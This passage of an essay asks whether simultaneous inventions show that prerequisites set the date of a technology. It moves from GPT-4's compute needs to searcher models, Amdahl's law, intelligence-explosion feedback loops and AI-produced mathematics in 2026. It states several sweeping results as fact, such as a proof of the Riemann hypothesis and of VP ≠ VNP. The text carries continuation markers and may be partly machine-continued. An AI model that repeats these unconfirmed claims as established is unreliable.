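In a modern example, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that there wasn't enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023, until around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022. They don't show the calculation, but a rough version is possible.

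OpenAI has not published the details, but outside estimates suggest that it used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for roughly 95 days. If each chip ran at a third of its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. 2020 is a reasonable date because Nvidia launched the A100 that May, and 25,000 of them at around $10,000 each would have cost $250 million, or about 4 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in that financial year.

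An earlier date is also reasonable. Nvidia's previous chip, the V100, was about 2.5 times slower, so the same job would have taken some 62,500 of them. They would have cost about $600 million, roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2018. A rich government could have bought them, but nobody then had good reason to think that a language model was worth that much. So the wait was either two years or four, depending on how much somebody would have been willing to spend.

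The computing power needed also depends on ideas. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, V3, that generally matched or beat the original GPT-4 with about a sixth as many training operations. By the same arithmetic, the 10,000-chip machine that Microsoft announced for OpenAI in May 2020 could have done that much work in about three months. This ignores the smaller memory of the machine's V100 chips and DeepSeek's better training data. Researchers also needed years of experiments to find DeepSeek's methods. But it means the date when GPT-4 became possible depended on ideas as well as on Nvidia's chips.

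The *reasoning models* that followed look more like a classic multiple. Developers train these models by trial and error to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Google released an experimental one in December. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both published theirs on 20 January 2025.

The four-month gap between OpenAI and the Chinese companies is weak evidence that they worked independently. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but it had announced that this sort of training worked, much as Hancock had learned from Goodyear's samples that rubber could be improved. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are a better example of independent invention, since each seems to have worked out its own method after the same hint. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at only $294,000, on top of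 the cost of V3. Once a strong enough model existed, money was hardly an obstacle, so knowing what to try probably mattered a lot.

### Whether, when, in what order and in what form

The prediction that humanity will develop the same technologies in the same order and the same way combines several claims, and independent inventions of the same thing support some of those claims much better than others.

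Simultaneous inventions most strongly support the claim that a technology will be invented eventually. If several people are working on something useful and it is physically possible, losing one of them rarely prevents it. But in almost none of the famous cases was anyone trying to stop the invention, so they are weak evidence on whether a determined ban could work. Barnett and colleagues rely on other history for that, pointing out that nuclear weapons spread despite treaties and that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from leaving the country.

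Barnett and colleagues explain each exception separately. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and that human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call any technology unimportant after people give it up. The objection is fair unless someone says in advance which technologies are important enough to count. Barnett and colleagues do this for full automation, but we can't test that prediction against the past.

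Multiples are much weaker evidence about when a technology will come, since two inventors can arrive together long after an invention became possible. The essay itself accepts that people can delay a technology. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, gives two good examples of delay, the Aztecs' unused wheels and the loss of Roman concrete. Drago also argues that general AI is decades closer because Google chose to publish the design behind modern language models and donors chose to fund OpenAI. Those choices probably did speed up progress, but Drago's evidence for "decades" is that experts have shortened their forecasts, and forecasts can also shorten because people learn that a technology was always closer than they thought.

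The order in which technologies appear is fixed only where one needs another. GCHQ and the American cryptographers took the same steps in different orders, and Drago notes that nothing requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. Governments have also changed the order on purpose. Subsidies made solar and wind power cheap sooner than the market would have, and the United States put people on the moon when there was almost no commercial reason to go.

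The form of an invention is more fixed in some cases than in others. Cocks and the MIT group found almost the same cipher because few mathematical operations are easy to do and hard to undo, but Kilby's and Noyce's chips differed a great deal. Another critic of the essay points to movable type, which changed Europe far more than China, partly because a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters.

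The disagreement about full automation is largely about what form AI will take. Both sides expect very capable AI, but Drago thinks companies could build competitive systems that help people work instead of replacing them. Examples of simultaneous invention such as aluminium, jet engines and telephones can't show whether that is possible. The essay's better argument is the economic one about the cleaning robots, which doesn't depend on simultaneous invention.

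## If prerequisites set the date, how much time could greater intelligence save?

The conclusion of the argument from multiples is that greater intelligence would have brought most inventions only a little earlier. A simple model helps show when that follows.

Suppose the last prerequisite for an invention has just arrived, and *N* people start looking for it. Each has the same constant hazard rate, *h* per year, of finding the invention. Their combined rate is *Nh*, so the first success takes 1/(*Nh*) years on average. The other *N* − 1 people then take another 1/((*N* − 1)*h*) years on average to produce a second success.

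If five searchers each have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year (roughly a 10 per cent chance of success each year), the first success takes 2 years on average, and the second comes an average of 2.5 years after that. In this model, the average wait for the first success is always shorter than the average gap between the first and second. So if independent inventors succeed close together, it seems the world can't have waited long for the first of them.

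If each searcher were ten times as able, meaning that *h* rose from 0.1 to 1, the average wait would fall from 2 years to 0.2. If the prerequisites took 20 years to arrive, the whole process would then take 20.2 years instead of 22, so on these assumptions ability hardly affects the date.

### Why short gaps can hide long waits

One problem is that many rivals stop when they hear of the first success. Suppose that the news takes a year to reach them and that they all then give up. We would record a second inventor only when the gap was under a year:

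| Each searcher's hazard rate | Average wait | Inventions with a recorded second inventor | Average recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 years | 33% | 5.6 months |
| 0.01 | 20 years | 4% | 6 months |

The recorded gaps are almost the same in both rows, although the wait in one is ten times as long as in the other. The rows differ mainly in how often a second inventor appears at all. The frequency of multiples is therefore better evidence about waiting times than the gaps, but the famous lists give only the gaps.

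The model also assumes that everyone starts as soon as the last prerequisite arrives. If nobody starts for ten years, the average wait rises to 12 years while the average gap stays at 2.5. Something like this happened with the jet engine. Whittle and von Ohain found their backers within a month of each other, several years after such an engine had probably become possible. Different starting dates can instead make the gap overstate how long the work takes. If two teams each need a year but begin ten years apart, the gap is about ten years.

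A constant hazard rate can fit badly, as it does for aluminium. Hall succeeded 15 years after Gramme's dynamo, and Héroult succeeded about two months after Hall. If five people had been searching all that time, at a constant rate that made the average wait for the first success 15 years, the chance of a gap as short as two months would have been about 1 per cent. People may remember the case partly because the gap was so short. The rate was probably also much higher in 1886 than in the 1870s, and the gap depends only on the later rate.

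Finally, invention takes work as well as luck. If two equally good teams start together and each needs five years to build the device, the gap between their finish dates will be close to zero, even though faster workers could have saved most of the five years.

### When the prerequisites are inventions too

The model treats the 20 years of waiting for prerequisites as fixed. But most prerequisites are inventions, and more capable people would have made those sooner too.

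Suppose the 20 years consist of ten steps, each of which depends on the one before. Each step takes 1.5 years of thought and half a year of physical work, such as building apparatus and running experiments. If people think ten times faster, a step takes 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 years, and all ten take 6.5 years. The tenfold improvement that saved 1.8 years in the first model now saves 13.5 years. But the physical work still takes five years, however fast people think.

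Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a calculation does nothing for the rest. The result depends heavily on how the time divides:

| Speed of thought | Mostly thought (1.5 years + 0.5 per step) | Mostly physical work (0.5 years + 1.5 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2 times | 12.5 | 17.5 |
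| 10 times | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| 100 times | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 15 |

Nobody has measured this division for the history of technology, and it surely varies widely. Lederberg's experiment on bacteria took less than two months after decades of neglect, while the light sources for extreme-ultraviolet printing needed years of trials.

Faster thinking alone can't bring the total below the five years of physical work, but better thinking might. If clever planning halved the physical work, the ten steps would take 4 years at ten times the ordinary speed of thought. If instead the steps could be done two at a time, they would take 3.25 years. An inventor might also find a route that skips some steps, as Britain did with long-wave radar.

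The physical work may also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. Binder calculated that such a system could double in size in weeks. Nobody has built the machines yet, but the calculation suggests that building times could be shorter than they are today.

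Epoch AI, a research group, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It recommends choosing one technology, specifying the number and speed of AI workers, and estimating how long they would take to build it. This is a good way to use the ten-step model, because the steps for a vaccine are very different from those for a starship.

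### All the evidence comes from people

Every inventor on the lists of multiples was human, so the lists give some evidence about what happens when one able person replaces another, but almost none about minds that differ from ours as much as ours differ from a chimpanzee's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of superhuman AI, has long compared humans with chimpanzees to make this point. A human brain is only about three or four times as big as a chimpanzee's, but no number of chimpanzees would ever invent radar. In the model, their hazard rate is zero, so multiplying it by ten changes nothing. A similar step beyond human ability might make possible some inventions for which our own hazard rate is zero, so a list of multiples would leave them out.

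The comparison has a limit, because people with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed or smelted metal. Their intelligence was necessary for what came later, but it did very little without the prerequisites. Kroeber made this point about Aristotles among the cave-dwellers.

A better mind might manage with fewer prerequisites, and some human inventors have worked out designs long before anyone could build them. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, showed that rockets could reach space. To reach a speed *v* with exhaust that leaves at speed *u*, a rocket must start with e^(*v*/*u*) times its final mass. Escaping the earth's gravity takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. The rocket's starting mass would have to be about 73,000 times its final mass with gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, but only 12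 times with liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.5 kilometres a second.

As Epoch AI notes, the first rocket reached space 41 years later. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early with his plan to relay signals around the world through three satellites fixed above the equator. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples because they came true. They support both sides of the argument, because someone could find the right design decades ahead by thought alone, but the rocket still had to wait for pumps, alloys, guidance and a government willing to pay.

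A better mind might also need fewer experiments. In a 2008 thought experiment, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes a more practical test, which is to measure how fast an AI could work out general relativity if it had seen only data from before 1700.

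General relativity is a good choice because its prerequisites were of different kinds. Newton already had evidence from pendulums that gravity accelerates all materials equally, which was Einstein's starting point. The geometry of curved space came only in the nineteenth century, but it is mathematics, so a strong enough reasoner could have invented it without new observations. The main observation Einstein could check his theory against was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. Astronomers identified that drift in 1859, and nobody in 1700 could have measured it.

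So an AI limited to data from before 1700 might conceivably write down the right equations, but it would have little reason to prefer them to Newton's. If that is right, greater intelligence can replace prerequisites that come from reasoning much more easily than those that come from measurement. Success in Patel's test would still count strongly against the idea that discoveries can't come before their usual prerequisites.

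### Cells, colliders and clinical trials

Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he imagines that people recognise the first AI smarter than any human on 12 February 2045. That is the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had predicted runaway progress by that year. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the next day.

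Kelly's best argument is that gathering new data takes time. Nobody can learn how cells age just by reading all the published research, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them means watching cells and animals for days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Researchers can speed up a simulation, but they have to check it against the real process, which runs at its own speed.

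This argument is strong against overnight transformation but much weaker against large gains over a decade. Kelly expects a super-AI to accelerate discovery significantly. In the ten-step example, he argues that the five years of physical work remain. Someone could accept that and still expect 20 years of progress in six or seven.

The scenario Kelly mocked, in which an AI solves the protein folding problem in a few hours, also illustrates how thought can replace experiments. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved one part of that problem, predicting a protein's shape. It could often do in minutes what had taken laboratories months, which saved a great deal of later experimental work. But it had learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scientists had spent about fifty years determining by experiment.

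The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version of the essay, adds that science needs imagination, perseverance and intuition, which humans can supply. This argument is less convincing, since nothing obvious prevents an AI from having them.

Another argument for modest gains is that intelligence itself may have a ceiling. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes a conjecture that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, so that beyond some point every improvement is marginal. Under the same conjecture, machines will still gain from faster processing and unlimited memory. A ceiling on the quality of thought would not limit its speed or the number of thinkers.

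In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly and call it transformative. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effect on society more than AI's abilities will. Two of them earlier made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

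Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. They think most people stop there and should also ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. They criticise both those who treat existing institutions as fixed and those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle.

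This is mainly a claim about deployment, the last of the four stages of an invention, so someone who expects the first three stages to speed up tenfold could still accept it. The two sides can seem to disagree more than they do because one dates the drug by its discovery and the other by its use in hospitals, which is the only date that matters to a patient.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, only part of the thinking will speed up. Suppose that 0.5 of the 1.5 years of thought in each step is open-ended judgement that stays at human speed, while AI does the rest ten times faster. Each step then takes 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1 years, and the ten steps take 11 years instead of 6.5.

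### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, written in 2024, borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way the value of extra intelligence depends on what else is in short supply. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that can limit it:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware
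- a lack of data
- complexity or chaos that nobody can predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI at first, but he expects AI to gradually find ways around many of them. For example, a very intelligent AI might develop a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help build the collider that provides the missing data.

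For biology, he predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

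Amodei gives several reasons to think that skill limits these discoveries. The same researchers often make more than one of them, many came years later than they could have, and the successful projects were often small and attracted little interest at first. The repeated success of the same researchers is the weakest reason, because a scientist who makes one great discovery also gets better students, more money and more attention for the next.

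Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from a bacterial immune system. He writes that this immune system had been known since the 1980s and that people took another 25 years to see its use. This overstates the wait. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew that they belonged to an immune system until about 2005 to 2007. By 2012 two groups, one led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier and the other by Virginijus Šikšnys, had independently shown how to direct the system's cutting protein to a chosen piece of DNA.

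The wait after the last discovery was therefore about five years or less. The earlier delay of nearly two decades is harder to judge. Biologists recognised the immune system by matching some of its DNA to known viruses, and in 1987 they had few virus sequences to compare it with. A more perceptive researcher might have spotted the match several years earlier, but probably not 25 years earlier.

The ten-step model gives a rough test of Amodei's prediction of a tenfold gain. If each step takes 1.5 years of thought, even instant thought makes progress only four times faster. A tenfold gain is possible only if unavoidable physical work, done one step after another, takes no more than a tenth of the time research takes now. Amodei relies on parallel work to meet this condition, since he thinks most of the important discoveries don't depend on one another. That is plausible for many tools in biology,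 but less so for a treatment that must go through several rounds of trials.

He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. Although the average speeds are similar, the two views are consistent if the main obstacle is a fixed delay. If a few rounds of experiments and building take four years no matter what, nobody can finish in one year, but a huge number of projects could go through those rounds in parallel.

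In the model, having ten times as many searchers shortens the wait as much as making each searcher ten times as able, provided that they search independently. The millions of copies may not search independently, because copies of one system may share the same mistaken beliefs. Bell's engineers all removed the oxide layer from their transistors, and a million more engineers with the same training might have done so too. Developers could reduce the problem by training the copies differently, and Amodei suggests specialising some of them.

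### Could AI research speed itself up?

Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the same limits will keep the effect fairly small. People who expect much larger gains usually disagree with him about the size of this effect.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Today that effort comes mostly from people. Once most of it comes from the AI itself, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, and growth accelerates unless further improvement gets harder just as fast.

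Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how long each round takes compared with the last. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds two years. If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, progress slows. Yudkowsky's case for the fast version relies partly on evolution, which produced the large difference between apes and humans, apparently without needing much more search for each improvement. This is suggestive, but natural selection and engineering differ enough that it is hard to infer a number from it.

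In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three possible feedback loops: AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or help make more chips. The software loop could be the fastest because it doesn't need new factories. The other two would face constraints like those that delayed extreme-ultraviolet printing for thirty years.

Even the software loop involves a kind of physical work, because researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time on a limited number of chips. Researchers who thought a hundred times faster would spend most of their day waiting for those chips unless they could learn as much from smaller tests.

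Patel is more optimistic, partly because AI research has many measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and also expects a year with automated researchers to bring as much progress as there is between GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and GPT-6. Other forecasters disagree most about this feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research.

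Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the software loop would produce about ten years of progress in six months at some point in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu had put human-level AI about three decades away.

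Erdil's belief that full automation is inevitable, because each technology leads to the next, is compatible with expecting many of the steps to need more chips, data and time. Erdil also agrees with Kokotajlo that even a 20 per cent chance is high enough for governments to need a serious plan.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such forecasts depend more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical knowledge. They recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams's mistake is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but it is less of an objection to Bostrom, who gives a mechanism for the acceleration and says what would stop it.

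### Does a short gap mean a short lead?

If independent inventors usually succeed within months of each other, perhaps nobody can stay ahead in AI for long. Chinese companies published two reasoning models in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first.

In many past cases, one side kept its lead for longer than the gap between its invention and its rival's. Britain's cavity magnetrons and ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines are examples. A rival who has the same idea at the same time may still be unable to use it on the same scale.

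The gaps are also short partly because the rivals were about equally able. Suppose two companies each have a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. The first success comes after one year on average, and the other company succeeds two years later on average. If one company becomes ten times as able, it will probably succeed within a few months, but the other will still need two more years on average. In the longer, ten-step example, if both teams start on the same day, a team that thinks ten times faster finishes in 6.5 years and an ordinary team in 20, a gap of 13.5 years.

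Physical work can shrink such a lead. If one team thinks a hundred times faster than people and another thinks ten times faster, they finish the ten steps in about 5.2 and 6.5 years, a gap of only 16 months. This helps the slower team only if it can use equally good laboratories and factories. If the leader owns the only suitable ones, physical constraints will protect its lead.

Most inventions also did little to help their inventors make the next one. Hall's aluminium, for example, didn't make him a better chemist. An AI that does AI research might be different, because its owner could use it to pull further ahead. If models double in efficiency every year, a project with a four-month lead has models about 26 per cent more efficient than its rival's. If they double every month, the leader's models are 16 times as efficient. For this reason, Bostrom concluded that a very fast takeoff would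 probably leave one project far ahead, while a slow one would leave room for several.

A software feedback loop could run inside one company's data centres. A loop that includes making chips would depend on many suppliers in several countries, and some of those suppliers could sell to a rival or refuse to sell to the leader.

Copying works against all of this. A rival who learns that something is possible already has much of the benefit, as Hancock did with Goodyear's rubber, and a rival who steals a copy of an AI gets nearly all of it at once. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI safe, argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he warned, China could steal a superintelligence while it was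 still improving, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

A lead is therefore most likely to last when one side is much more capable at every step, when each success increases that side's ability, and when others can't copy the result. Few of the famous multiples met even the first of these conditions, so they are poor evidence that leads in AI will stay short. But belief in a lasting lead can also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that expecting AI to transform society creates pressure to build it first. If that pressure draws in several well-funded rivals of similar ability, they will tend to stay close together, at least until one of them has an AI that improves itself much faster than the others can improve theirs.

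## What does AI's recent research record show about insight and prerequisites?

A mathematical proof doesn't have to wait for an alloy, a boring mill or a clinical trial, so an AI system that solves an old mathematical problem does it mainly by reasoning further about what people already know. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved a great many such problems. Their results are the first large body of evidence about discovery that doesn't come only from human minds.

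### A third of the most famous problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. By early December, 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. As a yearly rate, it is about 70 times faster than before. The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

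Mentions are an imperfect measure of effort. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis only because they assume it is true, so a problem can be famous without many people trying to solve it. But these problems were not overlooked in the way that anaesthesia was, since solving one would have made a mathematician's career.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the suspicion that AI systems are mostly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can do by trying a huge number of cases until one breaks a general rule.

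OpenAI published the largest batch of results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Of these, 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper values very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

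That price excludes failed attempts. If the other 3,600 or so attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. Willison (2026) made the same point in August, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison understood the cost to be under $2,000 per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. (The company's statement, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could also mean $2,000 for all ten.) Even the higher figures are small compared with a mathematician's salary.

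The model produced no publishable results on about nine in ten problems. For most open problems, existing knowledge and a few hours of that model's reasoning were not enough.

### How old were the ingredients?

Some of the results used old methods. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation in two unknowns, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one in the next 18 years. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine's November report on the race took this as a sign of AI's current limits. The age of the technique also suggests that someone with enough patience and computer time might have set these records years earlier.

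The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's October results. It replaces a smooth shape with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about long-run behaviour. Sauer used the trick in a 2021 paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a later paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that the trick and both papers appear in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick had been in print for about five years and Sauer knew it as well as anyone, but he was stunned to see it used there.

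The age of the ingredients is harder to judge for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers already had a randomised method that fast. They also had a non-random one that was slower by a factor that never exceeds about 4 for any network anyone could build.

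The practical gain is therefore close to nothing, but people had wanted the result for decades, and Aaronson's wife Dana spent roughly two years on it. They already had the equipment and data they needed. Khanna and colleagues write that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they only checked and simplified the argument.

Two other results from the same week suggest that experts had been trying the wrong approaches. Leslie Valiant's conjecture of the late 1970s, known as VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but Valiant thought that the permanent of a large grid would need an enormous number of additions and multiplications. The AI proofs don't use Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate programme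 that mathematicians had built to attack a closely related question. According to Aaronson, the proofs compress the calculation in a highly non-trivial way and finish with diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor used in 1891.

The other result concerns how fast a computer can multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers. The number of steps grows roughly as *n* to some power, and in 1969 Volker Strassen showed that the power could be less than 3. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many colleagues were extremely confident that the lowest possible power was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. People who are sure that the answer is 2 have little reason to look for a proof that it is higher, and even Aaronson, who doubted them, had expected such a proof to be almost hopelessly hard. OpenAI's model also had a definite number to aim for, because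 the October results included a method that achieves 9/4.

The digital signature scheme HAWK is a useful case because its designers published it in 2022, so an attack on it could have gone undiscovered for at most about four years. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced an attack in July 2026 that effectively halves its key strength. For a strength of 128 bits, that would cut the work of breaking a key from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. One researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to develop the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

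The reviewers had strong reasons to find such an attack, though nobody has counted the hours they spent looking. The researcher also helped, at least by demanding more of the model. Willison quotes the instruction "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind (Quanta Magazine, 2026). From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved. Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had connected the solutions with the list. Most of the changes came before AI systems could do much research, so drawing attention to neglected problems was enough to settle many of them.

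### Two companies on the same day

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open for more than 45 years. OpenAI released its own proof later that day.

The two proofs are probably independent, in that neither company copied the other's paper. They prove slightly different limits, and Anthropic's is a little stronger. But Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar. A gap of hours is also weaker evidence of independence than it used to be. Elisha Gray could not have designed a telephone in an afternoon after hearing about Bell's, but an AI system that often solves research problems in three hours might conceivably have started after the news broke, knowing that a proof existed.

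Rival AI systems also have more in common than most rival inventors. They learn from much of the same text, and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites research suggesting that separately built language models represent concepts in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. Two such models may therefore share blind spots as well as ideas.

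An earlier case began in February 2026, when Epoch AI added some unsolved problems to a test of mathematical ability. By late March, according to Dahlgren (2026) in *AI for mathematics*, researchers had obtained solutions to one of them from models made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The problem concerned networks whose links can join more than two points. This case resembles Herbert Simon's lunchtime experiment with Planck's formula, because somebody else had chosen the problem and given it to each solver.

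The condition these systems shared is unusually easy to identify: they had all just become good enough at mathematics. The cases therefore support the claim that recent shared conditions explain why discoveries cluster. But because the shared condition here was ability, they don't support the next step in the argument, that ability matters little to the date of a discovery.

### When the answer needs an experiment

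Most inventions need experiments as well as thought. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test read the task and described an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip, and the model then received a report of the results. Each run could use at most 40 hours of chip time.

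Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, typically needing less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

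This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace some physical work. If the same factor applied to all the physical work in the ten-step example, a team thinking ten times faster than people would finish in about 3.7 years instead of 6.5.

Models may reduce the number of experiments needed partly by predicting some results in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best model closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score would stay the same as last time and making the best prediction that random variation allows.

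The tasks favoured the models, though, because scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes, whereas a turbine blade or a drug takes far longer to test. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scoring method, so the model had to work out for itself whether it was making progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but one would expect it if models do better where answers are easy to check.

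Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having another model classify 540 of the solutions that the AI systems submitted. None contained a component that was absent from the existing literature, and most adjusted a known recipe or combined known parts. The human experts invented no components either, and 72 per cent of their solutions were combinations of known parts. On problems like these, both people and AI systems make progress mostly by using what already exists.

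OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and, for the longer tasks, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Task length is given in the hours a person would need.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
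| Taking a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% |

The agents do best at watching a training run, which saves a researcher's time but doesn't make the run faster. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

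Comparable timings from laboratory science are scarce, but two examples from 2025 show the pattern. Google gave its "AI co-scientist" a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade on the subject but not yet published their answer. Within two days, the system listed their answer as its leading hypothesis. One of the team's earlier papers contained part of the idea, which made the task easier. The system produced only a hypothesis, while the team had spent much of the decade on the experiments that showed it was true.

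The other example comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its AI system suggested that ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, might treat a common cause of blindness, and people then tested the drug on cells. The project took about two and a half months from the first idea to a submitted paper. Finding out whether the drug helps patients would take years of trials.

### General relativity from the library of 1911

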